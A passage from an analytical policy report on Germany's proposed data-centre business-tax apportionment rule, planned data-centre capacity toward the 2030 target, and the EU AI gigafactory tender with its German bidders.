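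The bill also takes its definition of a data centre from a planned amendment to the Energy Efficiency Act. The government expected the amendment to be in force before parliament finished work on the tax bill. eco pointed out in August that the definition existed only in a cabinet draft, and the amendment is still waiting for a vote. If the tax bill passes first, it will refer to a definition that is not yet law.

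### Connection capacity or IT load

The industry association Bitkom supported giving host towns more of the tax in its August statement, *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026), but objected to using connection capacity as the measure. It wants to use rated IT load instead, which EU law already defines.

Bitkom's main argument is that a company may reserve power long before it builds. An operator could have a contract for 1 gigawatt but only 250 megawatts of finished data centre, with later stages many years away. Under the bill, the full gigawatt would count from the start.

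Suppose the same company also has a finished site in another town with 250 megawatts of IT load and a 300-megawatt connection. It makes €100 million of taxable profit, and both towns have a multiplier of 400%. The 90% of the tax that depends on capacity, €12.6 million, would be divided like this:

| | Town with the unfinished site | Town with the finished site |
|---|---|---|
| By connection capacity | €9.7 million | €2.9 million |
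| By IT load | €6.3 million | €6.3 million |

Both towns have the same working data centre capacity, but the first would receive more than three times as much under the bill. Bitkom argues that value arises where operators have built capacity. It adds that IT load already appears in design and planning documents, which the municipality usually has from the permit procedure for new buildings and extensions.

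eco prefers connection capacity. It accepts that installed computing power might reflect business activity more accurately, but says it would be more work to administer and would fluctuate with demand, making revenue harder to plan. This is a weak answer to Bitkom, which proposes the load a building can support, not the machines installed in it. That figure changes only when the operator builds or converts a hall.

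*Einkommensteuerreformgesetz 2027* (2026), a statement by eight national business associations writing as the Spitzenverbände der gewerblichen Wirtschaft, makes a better case for the government's measure. The associations consider connection capacity easy to determine and a fair reflection of the local resources that a data centre ties up. Other companies cannot use a gigawatt reserved for a data centre, even if the data centre uses only a quarter of it. Connection capacity is the more suitable measure if the purpose is to compensate the town, whereas IT load is more suitable for taxing profit where it arises.

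Connection capacity has another weakness that neither industry association mentions. A site that generates its own power, as EdgeConneX planned in Maintal, may have little or no contracted grid capacity. If a company with other data centres ran such a site, the host town could receive almost nothing under the bill despite hosting both a data centre and a power plant. Using IT load as the measure instead would avoid this problem.

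The government does not explain how to treat flexible connection agreements either. Since the bill uses the maximum agreed capacity, temporary limits would probably not reduce a town's share.

### What head-office cities would lose

If all multipliers are the same, the bill redistributes revenue between municipalities without increasing the total. In the example, the head-office city loses €12.5 million a year, 90% of what the company paid it before, but still has to provide services for employees who earn 99% of the company's wages.

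Cities with both head offices and data centres could gain or lose. Frankfurt would keep a large share of the tax from a local operator whose data centres are all in the city. If the operator expanded to Brandenburg, Frankfurt's share would fall with every megawatt added there. A small host town's share would also fall whenever its operator built elsewhere, although the company's total profit might rise enough to offset the loss.

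The headline of heise online's *Steuer-Coup gegen Bürgerproteste* (2026) refers to a shift of billions of euros, but the summary below it refers to millions for municipalities. At a multiplier of 400%, shifting €1 billion a year in tax between towns would require reallocating €7.1 billion of taxable profit, more than twice the 2025 investment in German data centre buildings and their equipment. A shift of billions in a single year is therefore unlikely for now, though the total could reach billions over several years.

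The rule would also affect what companies pay. If the head-office city had a multiplier of 480% and the host town 400%, the company's bill would fall from about €16.8 million to €14.3 million, because most of its profit would be taxed at the host town's lower rate. If the host town's multiplier were 280%, the company would pay about €10.5 million.

A company currently gains little by choosing a host town with a low rate, because little of its profit is taxed there. Under the bill, it could save millions. Towns that want a data centre might then undercut each other's rates, in effect returning part of their new revenue to the operator. Federal law limits this by setting a minimum multiplier. In April, the Bundesvereinigung der kommunalen Spitzenverbände welcomed a plan to raise the minimum from 200% to 280% in *Anhebung Mindesthebesatz Gewerbesteuer* (2026). The increase would matter more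 if the data centre rule became law.

### When the profit is somewhere else

The host town's €12.6 million depends on the company having no other business, making a large profit in Germany and running only one data centre. If any of these conditions changes, the town receives much less:

| Case, with 1% of wages at the site and a multiplier of 400% | Host town's revenue |
|---|---|
| The company's only data centre, €100 million profit | €12.6 million |
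| One of five data centres of equal size, €100 million profit | €2.5 million |
| The company's only data centre, €10 million profit | €1.3 million |
| The company also has another business, €100 million profit | €140,000 |
| The company makes a loss | Nothing |

The fourth case worries the municipal associations most. The rules for wind, solar and storage also apply only to companies with no other business. According to the Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund, firms increasingly add tiny or absurd sidelines to escape these rules, sometimes in agreement with the municipality where they have their head office. A larger canteen at the head office can be enough. The associations want the law to cover businesses that "almost exclusively" run data centres. This would stop the simplest form of avoidance, but the courts would have to decide how much other business is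 allowed.

Large corporate groups may not need such tricks. If a group arranges for its data centre subsidiary to transfer all its profit to the parent company, German law treats the subsidiary as one of the parent's sites for business tax. If the parent also sells software or groceries, the data centre could fall outside the special rule, and the tax would again be divided according to wages. The hyperscalers do much more than run data centres, so what a host town receives will depend heavily on how they organise their German companies.

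Profit can also arise abroad. A global cloud company might sell its services through a subsidiary in Ireland, which pays a German subsidiary its costs plus a small margin to run the data centre. With costs of €200 million and a margin of 5%, the German subsidiary makes a profit of €10 million, however much the group earns from the services. Tax authorities check whether such prices match what independent companies would charge, but a low margin can be legitimate for a company that takes little risk. The apportionment rule divides only the profit taxed in Germany.

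The tenants of a colocation data centre, such as banks or cloud providers, often earn more than the colocation company, and each business pays tax on its own profit. Since a bank does not exclusively run data centres, its tax would still be divided among towns according to wages. If it has no staff in the rented hall, the host town gets nothing from the bank's profit, even if the servers there process all its payments.

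New data centres may also make no taxable profit for years. For machines bought between July 2025 and the end of 2027, German companies can deduct up to 30% of the price in the first year. On €500 million of servers, the deduction could reach €150 million, more than the profit in the example. A growing operator could therefore owe no business tax while its host town puts up with construction traffic.

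A town can expect more tax from a company that already has profitable sites elsewhere. The tax office divides the company's total profit among its host towns, so a town with a new site would also tax part of the profit from the older ones. This share could be large from the first year of operation because contracted capacity would count even before anyone uses it.

### How municipalities reacted

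The associations of counties and smaller towns predictably welcomed the rule and its weights, since their members are more likely to have a data centre than a large head office. They said the rule was only part of a fair share for host towns, because data centres also need power lines and substations.

The Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund also want the government to check later whether host towns have actually benefited. The government plans no evaluation because, it says, the bill barely changes administrative costs, but that has nothing to do with whether the money reaches the towns. A check after a few years would be useful because there are so many ways for the profit to be taxed elsewhere.

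The federal government expects the bill's income tax cuts to cost municipalities as a whole €686 million in 2027 and €944 million in 2028. Municipalities already run deficits of about €30 billion a year. In July the coalition promised that the federal government would cover part of the losses, and the associations insist that it keep this promise. The data centre rule cannot make up for the rest, because it only moves money between towns.

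In Brandenburg, the regional newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung (MOZ) called the bill a "Geldregen", or windfall, in its headline. MOZ's *Rechenzentrum in Brandenburg* covers the reactions of the state's municipalities and the position of its digital minister, Benjamin Grimm. Brandenburg has good reason to favour the rule because many of the companies planning sites there have their main offices elsewhere, so its towns would mostly gain tax revenue.

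In a town of 35,000 people, about the size of Dietzenbach, €12.6 million would be €360 per resident each year before deductions. If the operator reported a profit of only €10 million, it would be €36 per resident. A council voting on a zoning plan cannot know which figure is closer, because the reported profit depends on company structures and prices within the group, which the operator can change later. Experience won't help much before 2030, because the tax office can settle the 2027 tax only after companies file their returns in 2028 or later.

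The rule could also lead to calls for other exceptions. The Bundestag's research service noted in 2024 that tax lawyers expected each new exception to bring demands for more, for example from towns crossed by new power lines. In their statement on the data centre bill, the two municipal associations asked for the same 10/90 split to apply to public charging stations for electric lorries.

### Guaranteed payments

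A town could avoid much of this uncertainty if the operator agreed to pay it a fixed minimum each year. The consultancy Baker Tilly examined guaranteed payments and business tax for hyperscale data centres in a 2024 opinion for the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia. The firm noted that host towns gained few jobs and little revenue in return for a lot of land and energy, and suggested considering a rule like the one for wind power.

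A guaranteed payment would not depend on profits, the number of employees or the group's structure. However, German law does not allow a developer to pay into a municipality's general budget in return for a favourable council vote on a zoning plan. Officials who arranged such a payment could face a corruption investigation. A developer can agree to pay for costs that its project causes, such as a new road.

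The Renewable Energy Act expressly allows wind and solar operators to pay nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour without breaking anti-corruption law. The municipal associations want the federal and state governments to consider similar arrangements for data centres. At the same rate, a data centre that uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year would pay its host town €1 million, even in a year when its owner made no taxable profit in Germany.

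## Data centres being built and planned

Bitkom expects companies to invest €23.5 billion in German data centres in 2026, a record and 57% more than in 2025. Capacity is growing much more slowly, by about 11%. The association published both figures in its yearly study on 3 November. Hesse is still the leading location, and Bitkom called Brandenburg the "shooting star".

### Why spending grew faster than capacity

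The €23.5 billion figure for 2026 almost certainly includes computer hardware as well as construction. An increase of 57% implies about €15.0 billion for 2025. Hintemann's *Deep Dive Rechenzentren* gives nearly the same total for that year, €15.3 billion, made up of €3.3 billion for buildings and their technical equipment and €12 billion for computer hardware. Part of the 2026 money therefore replaces old machines and adds no capacity.

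AI probably explains much of the rest of the spending. Germany added 320 megawatts of IT load in 2026, and AI and high-performance computing grew by 140 megawatts. A megawatt of AI computers costs several times as much as the hall that houses them, and a shortage of memory chips has made servers of all kinds more expensive. Some of the spending also pays for halls that will open in 2027 or later.

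Construction spending would have to rise much further to meet the government's target. In 2025, buildings and their equipment cost about €13 million for each of the 250 megawatts added. Doubling the 2025 capacity requires another 2,660 megawatts between 2027 and 2030, or 665 a year. At the 2025 rate, that would cost almost €9 billion a year, excluding servers. The rate is rough because companies pay for halls before they open and also spend on modernising old ones.

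Brandenburg's percentage growth is high partly because the state started from only 44 megawatts, so one medium-sized site can double its capacity. The projects there are also large. Besides the Schwarz Group's site in Lübbenau, the colocation company Virtus has planned a campus of about 300 megawatts in Wustermark, west of Berlin.

### How the study counts

The study puts Germany's IT load in 2026 at 3,300 megawatts, including 670 for AI and high-performance computing. The total covers small IT installations as well as data centres, according to a dpa-AFX report on BÖRSE ONLINE.

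Borderstep models the country's stock of servers instead of adding up sites, so nobody can check the 320 megawatts added in 2026 against a list of data centre openings. The figures are partly a forecast because Bitkom published them two months before the end of the year.

A colocation hall adds to AI capacity only once a tenant installs AI computers there. If a tenant replaces ordinary servers in an existing hall with AI computers, AI capacity rises while the national total stays the same. The government could therefore come much closer to its AI target than to its overall target.

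### The forecast for 2030

The November figures that Frischholz reported do not make clear whether Bitkom expects a total of 5 or 5.8 gigawatts in 2030. Bitkom also expects data centres to use 35 to 38 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, compared with about 23 in 2026, which helps to narrow down the capacity figure.

| Assumption for 2030 | Total IT load implied by 35–38 TWh |
|---|---|
| Each megawatt uses as much electricity as in 2026 | 5.0–5.5 GW |
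| Average PUE falls from 1.42 to 1.32, utilisation stays the same | 5.4–5.9 GW |

The higher total is plausible if new sites are efficient enough to bring down the national average. If AI computers run closer to full load than ordinary servers, each megawatt of capacity will use more electricity and the total will be lower. Under both assumptions in the table, capacity falls just short of the 5.96 gigawatts the government wants.

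Bitkom expects data centres to use 56 to 70 terawatt-hours in 2035. In their second draft of the grid development plan, the four transmission operators assume that data centres will use 78 to 116 terawatt-hours in 2037 and 2045, according to the Bundesregierung. They base this on the connections that large users have reported they need, so it reflects what companies hope to build. This suggests that companies have plenty of plans for the 2030s, but meeting the 2030 target depends on how many they can finish in the next four years.

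### The largest projects

The federal government, which keeps no complete list of planned sites, knows more about some projects than the public does, but companies gave it the information in confidence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually announce how much they will invest and not how many megawatts they will build. The table therefore combines projects of known size with large investment programmes of unknown size:

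| Owner and place | Purpose | Power (MW) | Announced cost | Stage in late 2026 | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group, Lübbenau (Brandenburg) | Cloud and AI | 200 at first | €11 billion | Under construction, with a grid connection | End of 2027 |
| Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | AI for industry | 10–18 (estimate) | €1 billion | Running | Early 2026 |
| Amazon, Frankfurt region | Cloud | – | €8.8 billion by 2026 | Expansion of running sites | In stages |
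| Amazon, Brandenburg | European Sovereign Cloud | – | €7.8 billion by 2040 | Running | January 2026 |
| Google, Dietzenbach (Hesse) | Cloud and AI | – | Part of €5.5 billion | Under construction | – |
| Microsoft, Rhineland and Frankfurt region | Cloud and AI | – | €3.2 billion | Committed | – |
| NTT, Nierstein (Rhineland-Palatinate) | Colocation | About 480 | – | Preparing the site | – |
| EdgeConneX, Maintal (Hesse) | Colocation | More than 100 | – | Held up in the zoning procedure, no grid connection | – |
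| Dummerstorf (Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania) | – | 1,000 | – | Under discussion in late 2025 | – |

American companies are behind many of the new projects, as Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026) points out. Frischholz reports that Bitkom expects hyperscalers to become the dominant operators in Germany.

### Running

Deutsche Telekom's Munich site has up to 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, almost twenty times as many as the largest commercial AI installation known in Germany in late 2025. A modern GPU and its share of the server draw roughly 1 to 1.8 kilowatts, so 10,000 GPUs need roughly 10 to 18 megawatts.

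Telekom said the site would increase Germany's AI computing power by about half. Its IT load adds only 2% to 3% to the 530 megawatts that Bitkom counted for 2025. New chips do far more work per watt than old ones, and the company was probably comparing its site with a narrower group of systems than Borderstep counts. The government measures its target in megawatts, so even one of the country's most powerful AI sites contributes very little to it.

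Amazon's spending in the Frankfurt region is the largest programme nearing completion. Tech Europe's *Billions for new data centres* puts it at €8.8 billion by 2026 and also mentions the company's European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, which is meant to give customers more control over their data. Most of the capacity this money has paid for in Frankfurt should already be counted in the 3,300 megawatts.

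### Under construction

Schwarz plans to open its Lübbenau data centre at the end of 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026). Its first grid connection, of 200 megawatts, can supply an IT load of 140 megawatts at the current German average PUE, or about 170 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2.

The €11 billion works out at €55 million per megawatt of that connection, about four times what investors spent on buildings per megawatt in 2025. The sum must therefore include computers, later stages of construction, or both. It is similarly unclear what each investment announcement in the table covers, because a company can spend a billion euros on a large empty hall or a small one full of AI chips.

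Google is building its Dietzenbach site as part of a €5.5 billion programme it presented in 2025, which covers more than this site, as Stenlund reported. Construction is a good sign that a project will go ahead, but a site may not open at full capacity, because a developer can finish the first hall and then wait years for tenants or the rest of its power.

### Planned and announced

Whether a project has a firm grid connection is the most important fact about any data centre due to open by 2030, because a large site that still needs a new transmission connection is unlikely to open before 2032. It is also the hardest fact for outsiders to find out, because contracts between developers and grid operators are usually confidential.

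Nierstein matters most for the target among the planned sites. NTT, a Japanese technology group, plans to build about 480 megawatts there, which would add 16% to Germany's 2025 capacity if completed in full. Campuses of this size usually open one building at a time, so only part of it may be ready by the end of 2030.

The Dummerstorf project, near Rostock, would be more than twice as large. The technology site Notebookcheck described it as under discussion when reporting on Bitkom's 2025 study. At 1,000 megawatts, it would need a connection to the transmission grid. Unless the developer has already secured one, the project will come too late for the 2030 target.

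Microsoft announced its €3.2 billion programme in February 2024. Unlike many smaller developers, the company has the money to complete its projects. But an announced project can still fail when the developer has both money and a site, as happened in Groß-Gerau.

### Adding the projects up

The estimate below compares the large projects' potential contribution with the 2,980 megawatts Germany has to add between 2025 and 2030. It leaves out Dummerstorf and treats Amazon's Frankfurt programme and Telekom's site as part of the growth already counted for 2026.

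Google and Microsoft have together announced investments of €8.7 billion. This would pay for about 160 megawatts at Lübbenau's cost of €55 million per megawatt, or about 660 megawatts at €13 million per megawatt, the 2025 rate for buildings alone. Part of Microsoft's money may have gone into capacity that Borderstep has already counted, so 660 megawatts is probably an overestimate.

| Source of new capacity, 2025–2030 | Low estimate (MW) | High estimate (MW) |
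|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2026 | 320 | 320 |
| Lübbenau, first connection | 140 | 170 |
| Google and Microsoft | 160 | 660 |
| Nierstein | 0 | 480 |
| Maintal | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **620** | **1,730** |
| **Needed to double capacity** | **2,980** | **2,980** |

Even if they all succeeded, the projects in the table would provide less than 60% of the growth Germany needs. The other 1,250 megawatts would have to come from less prominent projects, mainly colocation sites, and from extensions to existing data centres. That equals more than 80 sites of 15 megawatts, the average size of Germany's hundred or so large data centres in 2025. In the low estimate, the gap is almost 2,400 megawatts, or nearly 160 such sites.

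Companies have announced enough projects to fill the gap. By late 2025, the announced projects totalled almost 5,500 megawatts. If the growth in 2026 came from these projects, about 5,180 megawatts remain, and companies would have to finish 51% of that capacity by the end of 2030. Without Dummerstorf, which probably accounts for 1,000 megawatts of the total, the share rises to 64%. Companies will announce more projects, but few large ones announced from 2027 onwards can obtain land, permits and power in time.

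Together, the projects and the market forecast suggest a total of 5.0 to 5.9 gigawatts in 2030. That would be 2.0 to 2.9 gigawatts more than in 2025, short of the 3 gigawatts needed to double capacity. The upper end depends on most of the well-advanced projects opening on time, and any delay at a site as large as Nierstein would noticeably lower the national total.

The outlook for AI capacity is better, although the identifiable AI sites are small. The government's target requires about 1.5 gigawatts more AI capacity than Germany had in 2025. Telekom's site and the first stage of Schwarz's Lübbenau site would together provide less than 200 megawatts of this, even if Schwarz used all the computers there for AI. An AI gigafactory could add more if a German bid succeeds.

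Most of the AI growth has to come from hyperscalers and tenants of colocation halls. They decide what to install much later than developers decide to build, so a list of construction projects can't predict that growth. Bitkom's forecast of more than 2,100 megawatts in 2030 would meet the target, but companies could put their AI computers in other countries if German halls open late.

### Wildberger's complaint about the pace

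Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger fordert mehr Rechenzentren für KI-Boom* (2026) reported on 21 July that the expansion of AI data centres was not going fast enough for the digital minister. He wanted businesses and investors to see it as a great opportunity. His appeal fits the government's approach, which relies on private companies for nearly all the money.

On 27 August, Wildberger told Bloomberg Television that Germany had a shortage of computing power and that demand would rise. He repeated the goal of quadrupling computing power by the end of the decade and said the authorities wanted to approve data centres faster, according to Nieuws.nl's *Minister* (2026). According to the Dutch report, he also wants to double the number of data centres, but the strategy's target is to double capacity, which Germany could do with far fewer than 2,000 new sites if they were large.

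The evidence for a shortage is strongest in Frankfurt, where very little data centre space is vacant. Demand from businesses is also rising. When Telekom presented its Munich plans in November 2025, Bitkom (2025) said that one in four German companies already used AI services from the cloud and that almost half would do so within five years. These figures do not measure how much computing the companies need, since one company training its own model can use more computing than thousands of companies that only run a chatbot.

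German data centres as a whole run well below full load, but computing power can still be in short supply because it is not easy to share. A bank's idle servers are of no use to a company that wants to train an AI model, and they usually have the wrong chips for it. The shortage is therefore mainly of modern AI hardware and of halls with enough power and cooling to run it. Building more ordinary data centres would do more to meet the overall target than to help AI developers.

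### What operators name as obstacles

About 80% of the operators and industry experts Borderstep surveyed for the 2026 study called limited grid connections the biggest challenge. These respondents have an interest in getting priority for their projects, but the grid operators' warnings and the experience of Bavaria's economics ministry support their answer. Money seems to be less of a constraint for the industry as a whole, since investment grew by more than half in a year.

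According to dpa-AFX, however, Bitkom called for cheaper electricity and faster planning at the November press conference. A lower electricity tax or an industrial power price would make German sites more competitive, but neither would add the substation switch bays needed for new grid connections. If a lack of connections is limiting construction, cheaper power would mainly raise the profits of data centres that are already connected. It could still influence which country a hyperscaler builds in when it has secured power in several.

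Local politics is a growing risk. The industry association eco warned in the spring that investments worth billions could fail because of a town council vote, as Frischholz recalled in November. Such a vote is harder for operators to plan for than a long wait for power with a known end date, because it can end a project after the developer has paid for land, expert reports and a reserved grid connection.

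Kilian Wagner, who is responsible for sustainable digital infrastructure at Bitkom, argued that the data centres will be built elsewhere if Germany doesn't build them. He said companies and private users will keep using digital services even if the country lacks capacity, so the computing will take place abroad and Germany will become more dependent. His argument is convincing for services that people already use, such as cloud storage, but less so for AI training, where the amount of computing that companies buy depends on its price and on how useful the models turn out to be.

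## The bid for a European AI gigafactory

An AI gigafactory is a computing site with tens of thousands of advanced chips, large enough to train very big AI models and run them for many users. A group of companies builds and operates it, and the EU and its member states support it by buying part of the computing time in advance. The German government wants at least one in Germany. The EU competition is about half a year behind the timetable in the March strategy. Deutsche Telekom, the best-known German candidate, had not decided by November whether to invest.

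### From AI factories to gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs the programme. The EU and participating countries use it to buy and share supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC has installed 12 supercomputers. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies free support with AI.

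Germany has two AI factories, and the federal government mentions both in its strategy. The JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) uses the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich. HammerHAI belongs to HLRS, the national supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, and focuses on manufacturing, engineering and research.

| | AI factory | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Public supercomputing centre | Consortium led by companies |
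| Source of money | Public budgets | Mostly private investors |
| Size | Up to about 24,000 chips (JUPITER) | At least 75,000 or 100,000 chips |
| Main users | Researchers, start-ups and small companies | Paying companies, plus users for whom the state buys time |

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a gigafactory to have three to four times as many chips as JUPITER, which means at least 75,000 for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reported that the planned sites would together more than double the EU's computing power for AI.

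EuroHPC counts chips by computing power, in equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. It expects bidders to install the newest models, so a site can meet the required number with far fewer chips. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 40,000 of them count as 100,000.

### Who pays

EuroHPC could not support gigafactories under its old rules. In January 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, extended EuroHPC's mandate through Regulation 2026/150. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, the regulation allowed public authorities either to pay part of the cost of the computers or to guarantee to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC chose the guarantee.

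The consortium therefore has to raise the money for the whole site, which EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and pay its running costs. Public payments begin only when the site opens, and continue for five years. The tender offers two sizes of project, each built in two stages:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Projects EuroHPC wants to select | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first stage (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
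| Minimum chips, full size (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases, first stage | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases, second stage | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. If all seven projects received the maximum, the EU would spend €5 billion and the countries another €5 billion. The Commission expects private investors to add more than €20 billion.

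The EU may also spend no more than 17% of what the consortium invests in computing equipment, which makes the maximum of €1 billion hard to reach. To receive the full amount, the consortium would have to spend almost €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone. Suppose a large site costs €5 billion to build, including €4 billion for that equipment. The EU could then buy computing time for at most €680 million. If Germany matched this, public buyers would spend €1.36 billion, or 27% of the construction cost.

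Only the first stage has firm funding. For a large site, that is €400 million from the EU and the host country together, or €80 million a year. The EU has committed €1 billion for all seven projects from its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament are still negotiating.

Germany faces little financial risk if its bidders lose, because a country's commitment lapses if no gigafactory on its territory is selected, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ. If a large German site wins, the federal government would need at least €200 million for the first stage and perhaps several hundred million more for the second.

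### Who controls the site and who may use it

EuroHPC is stricter about who controls a gigafactory than about who uses it. A company or public body controlled from within the EU must lead the project and make the decisions itself, not serve as a front for others. The site and the staff who run its critical systems must be in the EU. A public supervisory body has to approve major changes of ownership or purpose.

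Customers can come from anywhere in the world, although the operator must screen them. American hyperscalers may rent large blocks of capacity and run their own services there. The tender exempts those services from most of the sovereignty rules, because EuroHPC expects large customers to make a site profitable sooner.

The KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, had wanted stricter rules and asked EuroHPC in a letter of 2 March to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant position. The requirement for an EU-controlled leader largely meets that request. But a hyperscaler can still be the site's biggest customer, and if it provides most of the operator's income, the operator has to take its wishes into account.

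The computing time bought with public money is for users who serve the public interest. Finished AI services, such as translation or document analysis, will initially get half of this time at a medium site and 40% at a large one. These services suit public authorities and small firms without AI specialists. The rest will go to a platform where scientists and developers can build and adapt their own models.

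### A competition that started late

The cabinet assumed in March that EuroHPC would invite bids in early 2026 and choose at most five sites in the summer. The actual dates were later:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Companies and other groups submit 76 expressions of interest |
| January 2026 | The Council extends EuroHPC's mandate |
| February 2026 | Earliest date EuroHPC had planned for the call |
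| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC invites bids for up to seven sites, due on 12 November |
| 3 December 2026 | New deadline for large sites |
| Early 2027 | Expected decision |
| 4 February 2027 | New deadline for medium-sized sites |

The first round only tested interest and committed nobody. BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025) reported that the EU was then planning three to five sites with 100,000 chips each. The EU later raised the number of sites to seven because of the strong response, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

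EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) still described the call as "upcoming" in mid-June 2026. The new regulation had been in place for five months by then, so the earlier lack of a legal basis explains only part of the delay. Before it could invite bids, EuroHPC also needed a procurement agreement in which the participating countries promised money. Eighteen member states signed one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Getting so many governments to commit funds probably took much of the spring.

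National budgets then caused another delay. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to February so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It kept the deadline for large sites at 3 December. For technical reasons, all bidders had to re-enter their documents, even if they had already submitted them.

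The February deadline is 12 weeks later than the original, so a decision on medium-sized sites in early 2027 looks optimistic. The winners have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to open the first stage. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, but a contract signed in June 2027 would allow an opening as late as December 2028.

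The second stage can start only when new EU money is available, and the consortium then has 12 months to install the remaining chips. If the EU released the money in mid-2028 and the first stage was ready by then, the site could reach full size in mid-2029. An 18-month delay in the EU budget would push this to the end of 2030, the latest the site could be finished and still count in full towards the German target.

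### The German candidates

Telekom has said the most about its plans. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said on 9 November that if the company built a gigafactory, it would be in Bavaria. Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom was examining the project with partners and had made no investment decision. Höttges said the size could be in the hundreds of megawatts. The deadline for large sites was a little over three weeks after he spoke, but Telekom would have until February to bid for a medium-sized one.

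Höttges called the EU's terms disappointing. He said bidders had expected public customers to use 30% to 35% of a site, but that this share applied only to the computing part. In practice, he expected public customers to use 10% to 15% at most. He said operators would still have to keep 60% of their capacity available for public bodies, which would leave expensive machines idle. Telekom's investors, he said, could not finance a project on these terms.

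Under the tender, the EU and the host country can together contribute up to 34% of the investment in computing equipment, which is close to his first figure. The public share of a site's income would be lower, because customers also have to pay for the building, electricity, staff and interest. Counting only the €400 million that is firmly committed, public buyers would cover 8% to 10% of a site costing €4 billion to €5 billion.

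The 60% figure is harder to explain. In the tender's description of large sites, 60% is the share of publicly bought computing time reserved for developers' platforms, not a share of the whole site. EuroHPC does ask operators to make room, where possible, for exceptionally large public jobs such as training a big model, which could mean moving other customers' work. Höttges also had a reason to describe the terms as harshly as possible, because he still hoped for better ones.

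Schwarz Digits, which is building the Lübbenau data centre, is Telekom's best-known German rival. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named both companies among the competitors on the day the call opened. Lübbenau's first grid connection, about 200 megawatts, could power a full-size gigafactory, but this would leave less capacity for the cloud services planned there.

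Polarise, a Düsseldorf cloud company specialising in AI, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium (Polarise, 2026). It is far smaller than the other two, so its chances depend on its partners' money as well as its own experience. EuroHPC assesses bidders' financial strength and asks for evidence of future customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts.

The German candidates are competing largely with each other. EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, so two purely German winners are unlikely if there are only seven sites. A consortium can also spread its project over several countries, with one site in each. Germany could then, for example, host a smaller site linked to a full-size gigafactory in France, and would receive only part of the computing capacity and EU money.

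The timetable also favours companies that already have a power supply, because new transmission connections are unlikely before 2032. A large project needs 20 to 50 megawatts for its first stage and 150 megawatts for the second. Höttges said Telekom's difficulty was finding enough customers, not the site or the power supply.

### Berlin's conditions

In the strategy, the German government set its own conditions for a gigafactory. It will support a consortium led by a private German data centre operator, with a business model that pays for itself and serves the needs of European companies. It also wants researchers and public authorities, including the federal security agencies, to be able to use the site, and is pressing for some of the chips to come from a European designer.

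Berlin's demand that a German company lead the consortium goes further than the EU's rules, which would allow a French or Dutch company to lead a bid for a site in Germany. The host country has to match the EU's money, so the federal government can probably enforce its condition by refusing to fund a project led by a foreign company. Telekom, Schwarz Digits and Polarise would all qualify as leaders.

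The condition that the business must pay for itself matches EuroHPC's approach but is in tension with the other demands. EuroHPC expects public buyers to receive large discounts, so the most politically important customers would be among the least profitable. Security agencies may also need protection for classified information, which the tender does not require. If the federal government wants that protection, someone has to pay for the extra equipment and staff.

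Using chips from a European designer could make it harder to find customers for the gigafactory. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member who runs its IT subsidiary T-Systems, said that customers at the company's Munich site mainly wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that another type there was harder to sell and needed more explanation. A new European chip would also be harder to sell, because customers would have to adapt and test their software for it.

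The government did not get a binding rule on this point. EuroHPC only encourages bidders to add European hardware by the second stage, if they consider it mature and competitive. It is firmer on software, where it expects a European-controlled system to be running within four years of the opening. According to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware. Consortia may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups.

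### Is there enough demand?

Most of a gigafactory's costs are fixed, so an empty machine costs almost as much as a busy one. If a €5 billion site with 100,000 H100 equivalents has to recover its construction cost in five years, it needs €1 billion a year before electricity, staff and interest:

| Share of capacity in paid use | Construction cost per H100-equivalent hour sold |
|---|---|
| 100% | €1.14 |
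| 60% | €1.90 |
| 30% | €3.81 |

At 30% use, the operator would have to charge more than three times as much as at full use, and customers could go to a cheaper cloud provider. This is why Höttges cares more about guaranteed customers than about land or power.

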